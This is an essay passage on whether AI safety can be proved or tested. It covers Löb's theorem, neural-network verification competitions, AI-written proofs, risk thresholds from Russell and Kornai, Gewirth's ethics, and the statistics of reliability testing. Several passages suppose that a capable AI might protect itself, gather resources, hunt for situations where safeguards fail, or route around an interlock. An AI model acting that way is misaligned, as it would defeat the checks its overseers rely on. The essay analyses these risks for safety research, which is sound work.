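Too much trust causes a different problem, which MIRI's researchers called the procrastination paradox. Each agent leaves a job to its successor because it has a seemingly valid proof that some later agent will do it, so the job never gets done.

Some later work replaced proof with probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites two examples, reflective oracles and logical induction. Reflective oracles, from 2015, answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and answer randomly where a definite answer would be paradoxical. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as computation proceeds. A reasoner using it can become almost certain that its own system is free of contradictions up to a given length of proof, without first proving it. These results give idealised reasoners a probabilistic form of self-trust.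 *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

Engineers may not need any of these solutions. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about T, but people who reason in a stronger system can prove that T is sound. Weaver also mentioned restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. If the machine can't rewrite its proof checker, it only has to prove that after each rewrite, further changes will still need the checker's approval. It can prove this about its code without proving that everything the checker accepts is true. Löb's theorem rules out something more ambitious, an AI that justifies its whole system of proof from within.

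### Trained networks have no design

As Hibbard pointed out, AI's recent success came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. When programmers write a loop, they have a reason to think it will finish, and a prover can use that reason. A trained network is a long list of numbers that an optimisation process adjusted until the outputs looked right. It comes with no such reasons, so a verification tool has to work through the arithmetic.

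The usual method is to pass whole ranges of inputs through the network and calculate limits on the output. Suppose that an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of each neuron can establish only that the output lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating the halves separately narrows the limits to −0.5 and 0.5, but doubles the calculation. Splitting the range of each of 1,000 inputs in half would produce 2^1000 cases. Modern tools also track relations between neurons and would solve the two-neuron example at once, but in large networks they too lose precision and have to split ranges.

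Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported how far such tools had come by July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the networks in the main part of the competition:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly. |
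| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of one image stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The turn advice meets ten rules, each for a range of flight situations. |
| Classifiers for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the right label. |
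| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold everywhere in a space of two to six dimensions. |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network, VGG16, accounted for only 18 of the tasks. It was also the largest in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), so the maximum network size did not increase in 2026. Both reports call neural-network verification an open problem.

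The table also shows a trade-off between the size of a network and the scope of the guarantee. The tasks with millions of parameters mostly concern small changes to a single input, while the certificates that must hold everywhere belong to tiny networks. The chatbot tasks cover only separate classifiers, not the chatbot itself. These classifiers work on a numerical summary of the sentence and detect, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine.

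*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, keeps the same predicted next token, or piece of text, under tiny changes to its internal representation of one input. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it verified this property for 54% of the inputs at one size of change, but tests showed that some of the verified cases were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the known errors and lowered the share to 40%. The result therefore depends partly on testing, and the property is far short of good behaviour.

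Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, just as they can write programs that are easier to prove things about, but this makes the networks less accurate. One image classifier in the 2026 competition labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the best available tool could certify only 66.0% of them against changes of 2/255. A network trained to resist changes of 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be certified.

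Yao's *The Alignment Trap* goes further and presents theorems, which depend on strong assumptions, meant to show that no verifier will ever be able to handle highly capable AI. One theorem is that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. Roughly, this makes it as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables, and nobody knows a method for that which is always fast. Like Rice's theorem, the result is about a verifier that must handle every policy, including the hardest ones to check. Yao extends it to small error rates, but only to rates below the smallest non-zero rate possible. For a policy with 30 yes-or-no inputs, all combinations equally likely, that smallest rate is about one in a billion.

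Another theorem implies that safe policies are extremely rare, but only because it assumes that just one behaviour is safe. With m yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, there are 2^(2^m) possible behaviours, so for m = 4 only 1 in 65,536 would be safe. If safety instead requires a particular output in only k situations, a fraction 2^(−k) of behaviours are safe, which is half of them when k = 1. Training also doesn't pick a behaviour at random, so these fractions are not the probability that a trained system is safe.

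Yao's geometric theorem is weaker still. It states that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume because a tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe. That premise is false for a controller that never exceeds half the legal dose, since a small enough change leaves it legal. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This is a laxer standard than the theorem's, but the result hardly suggests that safe policies are impossible to find.

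The most important assumption is that a system is safe only if no input leads to catastrophe. A bound on the probability of failure does not require this assumption. Yao reasonably defends it on the grounds that a capable AI with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so an average over typical inputs could be badly misleading.

### What AI-written proofs change

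Until recently, the labour of writing proofs would have been enough to prevent anyone from proving an AI Friendly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and that Claude found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Earlier, in September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of that theorem, which took Claude 11 days and 13 million lines.

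Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that programs started from 239 of the project's test entry points will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

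The practical objection from Rice's theorem is much weaker now that proofs take little effort to produce. A gate that rejects all software without a proof used to reject nearly everything, because hardly anyone had time to write the proofs. The same change means an AI can do the deductive work for its own rewrites, which is what Yudkowsky was waiting for in 2005. With a fixed checker, it can do so without running into Löb's theorem.

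Trained networks have benefited much less. The 123 libraries are ordinary programs, with a structure that a prover can use. AI can also write better tools for verifying networks. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner. But it uses the same methods of calculating limits and splitting cases, and the number of cases explodes in the same way.

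The library proofs also assume a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and a real computer can differ from that model. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but still warned in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can have bugs.

AI-written proofs help least with the definition of what is good. "Does not crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it means the same thing for every software library and can be written without knowing what the library is for. An image library that turned every picture upside down would satisfy it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, wrote in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. An AI could draft a formal definition of Friendliness today and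 prove thousands of theorems about it, but people would still have to judge whether the definition was right.

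## How small would the probability of failure have to be?

Two quite different arguments put the acceptable chance of an AI accident that ends human life at about one in 100 million per year. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI with nuclear power, while Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, compared it with the natural rate of mass extinctions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with at least the general abilities of a person.) Kornai's limit looks far more extreme than Russell's because he expressed it as one error in 10^64 logical operations. He concluded that no physical safeguard could be so reliable and that only mathematical proof would be enough, although 56 of those 64 zeros come from the unit he chose.

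### Per demand, per hour, per year

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives examples of the limits that engineers already work to. The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to have at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing each time the reactor needed it. For aircraft flight control, the requirement might be one failure in a billion flight hours. For some railway applications, the suggested limit is one failure in 10^12 hours.

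The units differ because a shutdown system's failures matter only when something else has gone wrong, while flight-control software can cause a crash at any time during a flight.

The gap between the aircraft and reactor limits depends on how often the reactor needs its shutdown system. At one demand a year, the reactor limit allows a one in 1,000 chance of a failed shutdown per year. For an airliner that flies 3,300 hours a year, the aircraft limit allows a yearly chance of failure of about one in 300,000. That is about 300 times lower, not the million times lower that the two limits suggest. A failed shutdown also doesn't necessarily cause a meltdown, since operators have other ways to stop the reaction and cool the core.

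Small hourly risks add up across a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, they fly about 100 million hours in total. At the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the chance of such a failure during the fleet's working life is about 0.1. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts the same limit to one catastrophe per 114,155 plane years, but this assumes that a plane flies every hour of the year.

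Limits also depend on how bad the failure is. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an online post that collects standards from many fields, gives the US scale for airliners. Failures with minor effects may occur once every 1,000 to 100,000 flight hours. The allowed rate is 100 times lower for each of the next two grades of severity, and catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. The post also gives a US target for bridges, equivalent to a one in 4,300 chance of failure over 75 years.

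The council's limit for its waterworks is a one in ten million chance of failure per year, or about one in 90 billion per hour. That is about 90 times stricter than the limit for an airliner.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Developers of advanced AI have mostly set limits on what a model can do before they must add safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrasted these capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. In their example, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They considered such thresholds more principled, but their example gives no values for X and Y.

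*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives sample limits for illustration. One is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another, which the document labels fictional, is a 1% chance per year of economic damage of around $500 million. To stay below that limit, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, would have to protect the model to a specified security level. No developer had set an explicit limit of this kind when the document appeared. The document argues that regulators should eventually set these limits through a democratic process.

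The 10% figure shows why it must be clear whose risk a limit covers. The framework describes risk tolerance as a total for society and lets a developer divide its budget among capabilities. But if ten developers each used a full 10% allowance and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 65% per year.

Developers' own documents are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 22% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had described the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, but the evaluation recommended adding probabilities and severities, such as a number of deaths for biological risks.

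Experts do not agree on where such numbers should come from. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. Most wanted thresholds to have a justification, but they did not agree on what would justify a particular one. They also said that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking, and worried that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models.

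Russell told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, also attributes a figure of one in 100 million for extinction to Russell, but with one in a million for a meltdown.

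This makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, which is lenient if the limit should fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective allows a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, or 0.0001 expected deaths per year. With 8 billion people alive, the same expected toll would limit the chance of extinction to one in 80 trillion per year.

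Russell also said that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The executives in Whitworth's article put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, but didn't say over what period. If 10% were the risk for a single year, it would be at least 10 million times too high. Russell's multiplier is correct if the 10% covers about a century.

The table converts these limits to a yearly chance.

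| Event | Limit as stated | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| An AI helps someone damage critical infrastructure (illustration) | 10% per year | 1 in 10 |
| An AI causes damage of about $500 million (fictional) | 1% per year | 1 in 100 |
| Sizewell B's software fails to shut down the reactor | 1 in 1,000 per demand | 1 in 1,000, at one demand a year |
| An airliner has a catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1 in 300,000, at 3,300 hours a year |
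| A bridge fails | 1 in 4,300 over 75 years | 1 in 320,000 |
| A railway system fails | 1 in 10^12 per hour | 1 in 114 million, in constant use |
| An AI ends human life (Russell) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | The same |

### One error in 10^64 operations

Kornai started from radiation safety. Designers of radioactive equipment try to keep its emissions several orders of magnitude below the natural background, so that the added danger is negligible compared with the dangers people already live with. He applied this idea to AI in four steps.

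1. Five great mass extinctions have occurred in the past half billion years, so nature produces about one every 10^8 years.
2. An AI becomes an existential threat if it pushes "the wrong button", which he treated as an error in one logical operation.
3. Processors already perform about 10^9 operations per second, and nobody can defend a particular ceiling on future speeds. He therefore used a physical limit, one operation per Planck time (the shortest interval with a clear meaning in current physics), and put this at 10^56 operations per year.
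4. To err less than once in 10^8 years, the AI must err less than once in 10^8 × 10^56 = 10^64 operations. A safety factor of 10^s makes this one in 10^(64+s).

The third step contains a mistake. The Planck time is about 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds and a year is about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the maximum is about 6 × 10^50 operations per year. The limit should be about one error in 6 × 10^58 operations, or roughly one in 10^59. Kornai's figure is more than 100,000 times too strict. It also conflicts with another calculation in his article, which assumes about 10^44 operations per second, or 3 × 10^51 per year.

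The correction doesn't change his conclusion, because he compared the limit with the precision of physical measurements. Physicists know one property of the electron, its g-factor, to about one part in 10^12. They know most physical constants to nine or ten digits and the strength of gravity to only four, and gaining one more digit takes at least two decades. One part in 10^59 is 47 orders of magnitude more precise than the g-factor measurement. He concluded that nothing physical could restrain an AI reliably enough, whereas mathematicians know π to trillions of digits.

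But a safeguard can be reliable even if nobody has measured it precisely. If the town's chlorine tank is too small to poison anybody, it is enough to know its volume to within a few per cent. Kornai's argument would also rule out his own solution. If no physical device can get below one error in 10^59 operations, neither can the chip running an AI that follows a proof that it ought to behave well. He acknowledged that a large enough burst of gamma rays can always reset part of the chip's memory.

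### The method of bounds

Kornai wanted guarantees that trade precision for reliability, and he illustrated the idea with a library. Suppose someone with 1,000 books wants to keep the best set of 500 and plans to have a computer compare every such set. There are 2^1000 ways to choose any number of the books, and these fall into 1,001 groups by the number of books kept, from 0 to 1,000. The group that keeps 500 is the largest, so it must contain at least 2^1000 / 1,001 sets, or about 10^298. At a billion sets per second, the computer would need at least 10^289 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

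The true number of sets is about 25 times this bound. Calculating it would take more advanced mathematics, with more opportunities for error, and would not change the answer.

Some bounds of this kind already apply to every possible AI, whatever its goals or intelligence. For example, no AI will ever construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, because mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible. Kornai hoped to bind AI to a minimal ethical principle in the same way. The result would be a one-sided bound, which would rule out the worst outcomes but not specify how much good an AI might do. In the waterworks grid, it is a claim that a harm will certainly not occur. Kornai would therefore not need to define everything people value, which is the hardest part of proving an AI Friendly.

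Unlike the geometric theorem about the circle, which shows that something is impossible, a theorem of ethics would show only that an agent cannot act in a certain way without contradicting itself, and people contradict themselves every day.

Since published mathematics contains errors, Kornai also wanted the proof to be simple. He asked whether people would bet their lives on a theorem for $100. He thought most people would take the bet on Sylow's first theorem if they understood it. The theorem is a basic result in algebra, and its computer-checked proof takes 350 lines. He expected few people to take the bet on the classification of finite simple groups, because its proof then ran to about 20,000 pages and no machine-checked version was expected soon.

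### From agency to other people's rights

The ethical principle comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, respect the freedom and well-being of others who do the same. Kornai chose the argument because it assumes no moral values at the start. He listed its main steps, with numbers from a longer version by Deryck Beyleveld:

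- Step 1: I do something, or intend to do it, voluntarily and for some purpose.
- Step 2: That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
- Step 3: I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
- Step 4: My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
- Step 5: I have a right to my freedom and well-being, even if nobody else does.
- Step 9: Other agents with purposes have a right to theirs.
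- Step 13: Every such agent has this right.

The first four steps require little. An AI that wants to refill the town's reservoir presumably considers a full reservoir better than an empty one, and it can't fill the reservoir if someone has cut its power or locked it out of the pumps. Kornai noted that other writers had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources.

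Step 5 turns a need into a right, which seems to be the weakest point. A burglar needs an open window but has no right to one. Gewirth can reply that freedom and well-being are special because an agent needs them for every purpose. An agent that agreed others may take them away would be agreeing to lose its ability to act, which conflicts with calling them necessary. But the AI could value its power supply above everything, defend it by force, and still not believe that anyone has a duty to leave it alone.

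Step 9 relies on consistency. If I have the right because I am an agent with purposes, then every other agent with purposes has it too. An AI that has accepted step 5 might answer that it was only stating what it needs from others. It could then expect other agents to make the same demand of it, without being bound to comply.

Gewirth wrote at length against opponents who deny that there are any rights, or who claim rights only for themselves, but some philosophers remained unpersuaded. E. J. Bond complained that in Gewirth's work "moral evil is reduced to logical error." Kai Nielsen held that the central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that what remained was to find the faulty step.

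Kornai welcomed Bond's description because, if wickedness is a kind of incompetence, more competent AIs will avoid it and restrain less competent ones. He answered Nielsen that people should keep looking for holes in the argument, and that a formal proof should eventually replace the debate. This is a fair reply, since being sure that an argument fails doesn't refute it. But if a formal version included the step from needs to rights as a premise, a proof checker would accept the proof and Nielsen would still reject the premise.

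The argument also fits poorly with Kornai's own demand for simplicity. Gewirth's version takes 380 pages and Beyleveld's outline takes 60, all in ordinary English. To show that such arguments can be formalized, Kornai used Thomas Aquinas's remark that even God cannot create a mountain without creating a valley. That conclusion follows if a mountain is defined as land higher than the land around it. "Freedom" and "well-being" have no such agreed definitions. Kornai proposed to adopt whatever meanings the finished proof supported, but meanings narrow enough to make every step valid might protect very little. For example, a prisoner would still have "freedom" if the word meant only the ability to form a purpose.

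### Kornai's three difficulties

Even if Gewirth's argument were flawless, Kornai saw three obstacles to relying on it. One was that an AI might not recognise humans as agents with purposes. People think of goldfish as little more than automata and do not worry about their rights, and a much more intelligent AI might see people the same way. In response, he suggested that humanity could behave better towards its own members, that designers could build the ability to recognise agents deep into the AI, or that someone might prove that every agent ought to have this ability, though he admitted that he did not know where such a proof would start.

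An AI might also understand the argument and ignore it. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that someone willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily". Kornai compared this to self-deception, as when people know they shouldn't eat the cheesecake and eat it anyway. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could build an AI that never has conflicting drives. An AI could also use lesser machines that have no purposes of their own and to which the argument does not apply. Under Gewirth's principle, the AI would be responsible for what these machines do, but the principle would not stop them.

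A proof still binds only those who accept its logic. Kornai hoped for a further theorem, which he called a "son of Lindström" after a result about the limits of logical systems. It would show that no system of reasoning can get ahead of one that proves Gewirth's principle unless it proves the principle too. AIs that respect others would then have an advantage over those that don't, and would keep them in check. Kornai called these ideas speculative. An obvious problem is that an AI could drop every rule about rights, keep all its mathematics and physics, and apparently lose nothing that would help it win a fight.

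He also conceded that releasing an AI would be no less risky than raising another human being, who might become a new dictator. He therefore couldn't claim that the worst an AI might do would be less harmful than the worst an exceptional person might do. This risk is far higher than one error in 10^64 operations, so the plan would miss its own target even if it worked as intended.

### Does the limit have to apply to each operation?

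Dividing a yearly limit on the chance of catastrophe by the number of operations gives a safe limit for each operation. If every operation has at most a one in 6 × 10^58 chance of causing a catastrophe, then the chance over a year of 6 × 10^50 operations is at most one in 10^8, whether or not the failures are independent. But the limit for each operation is much stricter than necessary, because a system can exceed it by a wide margin and still meet the yearly limit.

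Suppose an AI has a one in a billion chance of containing a hidden fault that makes every operation disastrous, and otherwise never fails. The chance that any given operation is disastrous is then one in a billion, about 50 orders of magnitude above the limit per operation, but the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is also only one in a billion.

Readers of an earlier version of the argument raised this objection in an online discussion, also titled *Bounding the impact of AGI*. One of them recalled a comparison with computer chips, where a large share of transistor failures comes from rare events that destroy all of a chip's transistors together, such as a tree falling on the house and crushing the laptop. The chip is reliable the rest of the time because most of the risk lies in these events.

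The number of operations is also a poor measure of the number of opportunities to do harm. Under the same yearly limit of one in 10^8, a processor that performs a billion operations per second can err at most once in 3 × 10^24 operations, and one at the Planck limit at most once in 6 × 10^58. The second processor is not necessarily more dangerous, since both may control the same valve. If the valve takes a second to open, it can open at most about 32 million times a year, and the limit is one wrong opening in 3 × 10^15. If an independent interlock stands between the AI and the valve, and the AI attempts something disastrous about once a year, the interlock can fail at most once in 10^8 attempts.

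That is 100,000 times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B's software and would be very hard to demonstrate. But a gap of five orders of magnitude, rather than 47, is too small to show that only deduction could close it. A capable AI could also look for ways around the interlock, so designers would have to count its routes to the chlorine as well as its attempts on the valve.

### Why the natural background?

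Kornai's yardstick has a precedent in US nuclear regulation. According to *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, regulators want a plant to add less than 0.1% to the risk of early death or cancer that people already face. If Kornai used the same safety factor of 1,000, his yearly limit would fall from one in 10^8 to one in 10^11.

Unlike the nuclear rule, Kornai's compares different kinds of harm, because a mass extinction need not wipe out humanity. He assumed the next one would kill a billion people, which would leave most people alive. Events that would certainly end human life appear to be rarer. Using the estimate that outside causes destroy planets like Earth at most once in a billion years would make the limit at least ten times stricter.

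The person who started the online discussion expected instead that a better estimate of the background risk would allow AI to be a few orders of magnitude riskier. The limit depends heavily on whether the background includes dangers that people have created. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases have a one in 10,000 chance per year of ending human life. A limit of 0.1% of that would be one in ten million, ten times looser than Kornai's starting figure. But under this rule, an AI developer could add more risk as the world became more dangerous. Kornai avoided this problem by counting only risks that people cannot escape whatever progress they make. Even these may shrink, since people may learn to deflect asteroids.

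A rule based on background risk also ignores benefits, and one reader objected that caution can itself increase risk. Kornai's limit would rule out an AI that added a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, even if it halved a yearly risk of one in 10,000 from other causes and so saved far more lives on average than it took.

### Counting future generations

Kornai divided a billion victims by 10^8 years to get an average of ten deaths per year from mass extinctions, compared with about 500 from wasps, bees and hornets. The discussion's author called this a gross misunderstanding of existential risk because it leaves out everyone who would never be born. The criticism is sound, but the limit depends only on how often mass extinctions happen, not on the figure of ten deaths.

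Counting future people affects some rules more than others. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living 100 years. Extinction would then prevent 10^14 lives, about 12,000 times as many as the 8 billion it would end. A rule that caps expected losses becomes 12,000 times stricter, so its limit of one in 80 trillion per year becomes one in 10^18. A rule that compares AI with natural extinction doesn't change if both would end humanity, because the same future is lost either way. It does change if the natural disaster would leave survivors who could rebuild, which is one more reason to compare AI with human extinction instead of mass extinctions.

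Future generations also matter to the choice between deploying an AI now and waiting until it is safer. A ten-year wait for cures and cheap energy could be a large part of a lifetime for people alive today, but it is one part in 100,000 of a million-year future. By that measure, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the total chance of extinction by more than one in 100,000, even if the AI would have been very useful in the meantime.

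## Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

Testing can show that a system fails less than about once in 10,000 attempts, and for a few kinds of system it can show much lower failure rates. It usually can't show that a system meets the limits that engineers set for aircraft, or that Russell and Kornai proposed for AI, because showing that failures are rarer than one in N takes about 3N trials without a failure. Engineers have spent decades looking for a method that needs fewer trials. The most promising one uses a proof but doesn't require certainty that the proof is right.

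### The rule of three

Suppose that engineers run the waterworks controller through n simulated emergencies and it handles all of them correctly. Each emergency has the same unknown probability p of going wrong, and the results are independent. The chance of n clean results in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

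(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n.

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that the controller fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. To bound the failure rate at one in a billion, they need three billion such trials. For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3, as Ladkin (2015) sets out for safety-critical functions in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*.

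Drug regulators use the same rule. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial has a seizure, the upper limit on the seizure rate is one in 500. This is a bound, not an estimate, because a drug that never causes seizures would get the same figure in a trial of that size. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can therefore make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

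A nuclear operator applied this reasoning to its reactor's shutdown software, which was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) calculates that 4,603 simulated demands without a failure would establish that limit with 99% confidence. If the software fails during the test and programmers fix the fault, repeating the same test is not enough, because software that gets unlimited attempts will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each time, and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Littlewood and Wright therefore made the next test depend on when the failure occurred. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the software would have to handle 5,635 more without failing.

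They also warned against treating "99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands" as if the failure rate were known to be one in 1,000. The remaining 1% covers every worse possibility, including a system that nearly always fails.

### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take for flight software. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour than the usual aviation limit. Its mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. The wait would fall to 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000, but Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely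 allows more than ten. One failure also gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, and the rule of three would require three times as much testing without any failures.

The calculation assumes that the software receives ten inputs per second and that each test takes as long as real operation. Testing takes much less time when engineers can run tests much faster than real inputs arrive. If each test still takes a tenth of a second but the real system receives only one input per day, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years.

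The waterworks might be such a system. Suppose the controller makes one dosing decision a day. The council's limit of one in ten million per year then allows one dangerous decision in 3.65 billion, so the engineers need about 11 billion simulated decisions with no dangerous ones. At a tenth of a second each, 1,000 computers would finish in 13 days. But the simulator would have to produce every kind of situation as often as the real town does, including situations that arise once in a million years. If its programmers never thought of an earthquake that reverses the flow in a main, the test would not show what the controller does during one.

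Finding and fixing bugs during the tests does not help much either. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on a program called A1, which at first failed on 98% of inputs. After the programmers removed a few bugs, it failed on fewer than one in 1,000. On the fitted trend, each repair divided the failure rate by about four. The ten-hour mission allows a failure rate of only 2.78 × 10^(−15) per input, and if the trend continued, A1 would reach that rate after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 3.4 × 10^5 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

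In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same pattern in tests of a military-style command and control system. The programmers repaired the software after every failure, and a statistical model estimated how long it would run before failing again.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated time to next failure | Ratio |
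|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug worse than the old one, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

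### How much a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian analysis, in which the observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, there is therefore an even chance that it will run for another thousand without failing, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will run for another million. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer has to watch it run for a billion first.

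An engineer who knows the product would not start from ignorance, as Littlewood and Strigini admitted. So they asked how confident an observer would have to be beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer starts by giving it a 45.8% chance, and the test raises this to 50%. Almost all of the final confidence comes from the initial belief, so someone has to justify that belief by other means.

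A good record with earlier products is also weak evidence. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n attempts, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next system is not reliable enough. Combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

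Software this reliable may still exist. Airbus flight-control software has flown an enormous number of hours, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use independently designed backups. Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. The aviation guidelines they quoted set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one.

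### Why separate versions fail together

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining parts that are only fairly reliable. From the late 1970s, programmers tried to copy them by having separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and using the majority output. With three versions that each fail on a fraction p of inputs, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small.

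If the three versions failed independently, that would solve the testing problem. A few million trials can show that each version fails on at most about one input in a million. The vote would then go wrong on at most about three inputs in a trillion, and a system that votes once a second would have about a one in 90 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli pointed out that without independence, the same three versions could have up to about a 1% chance of failing in that hour.

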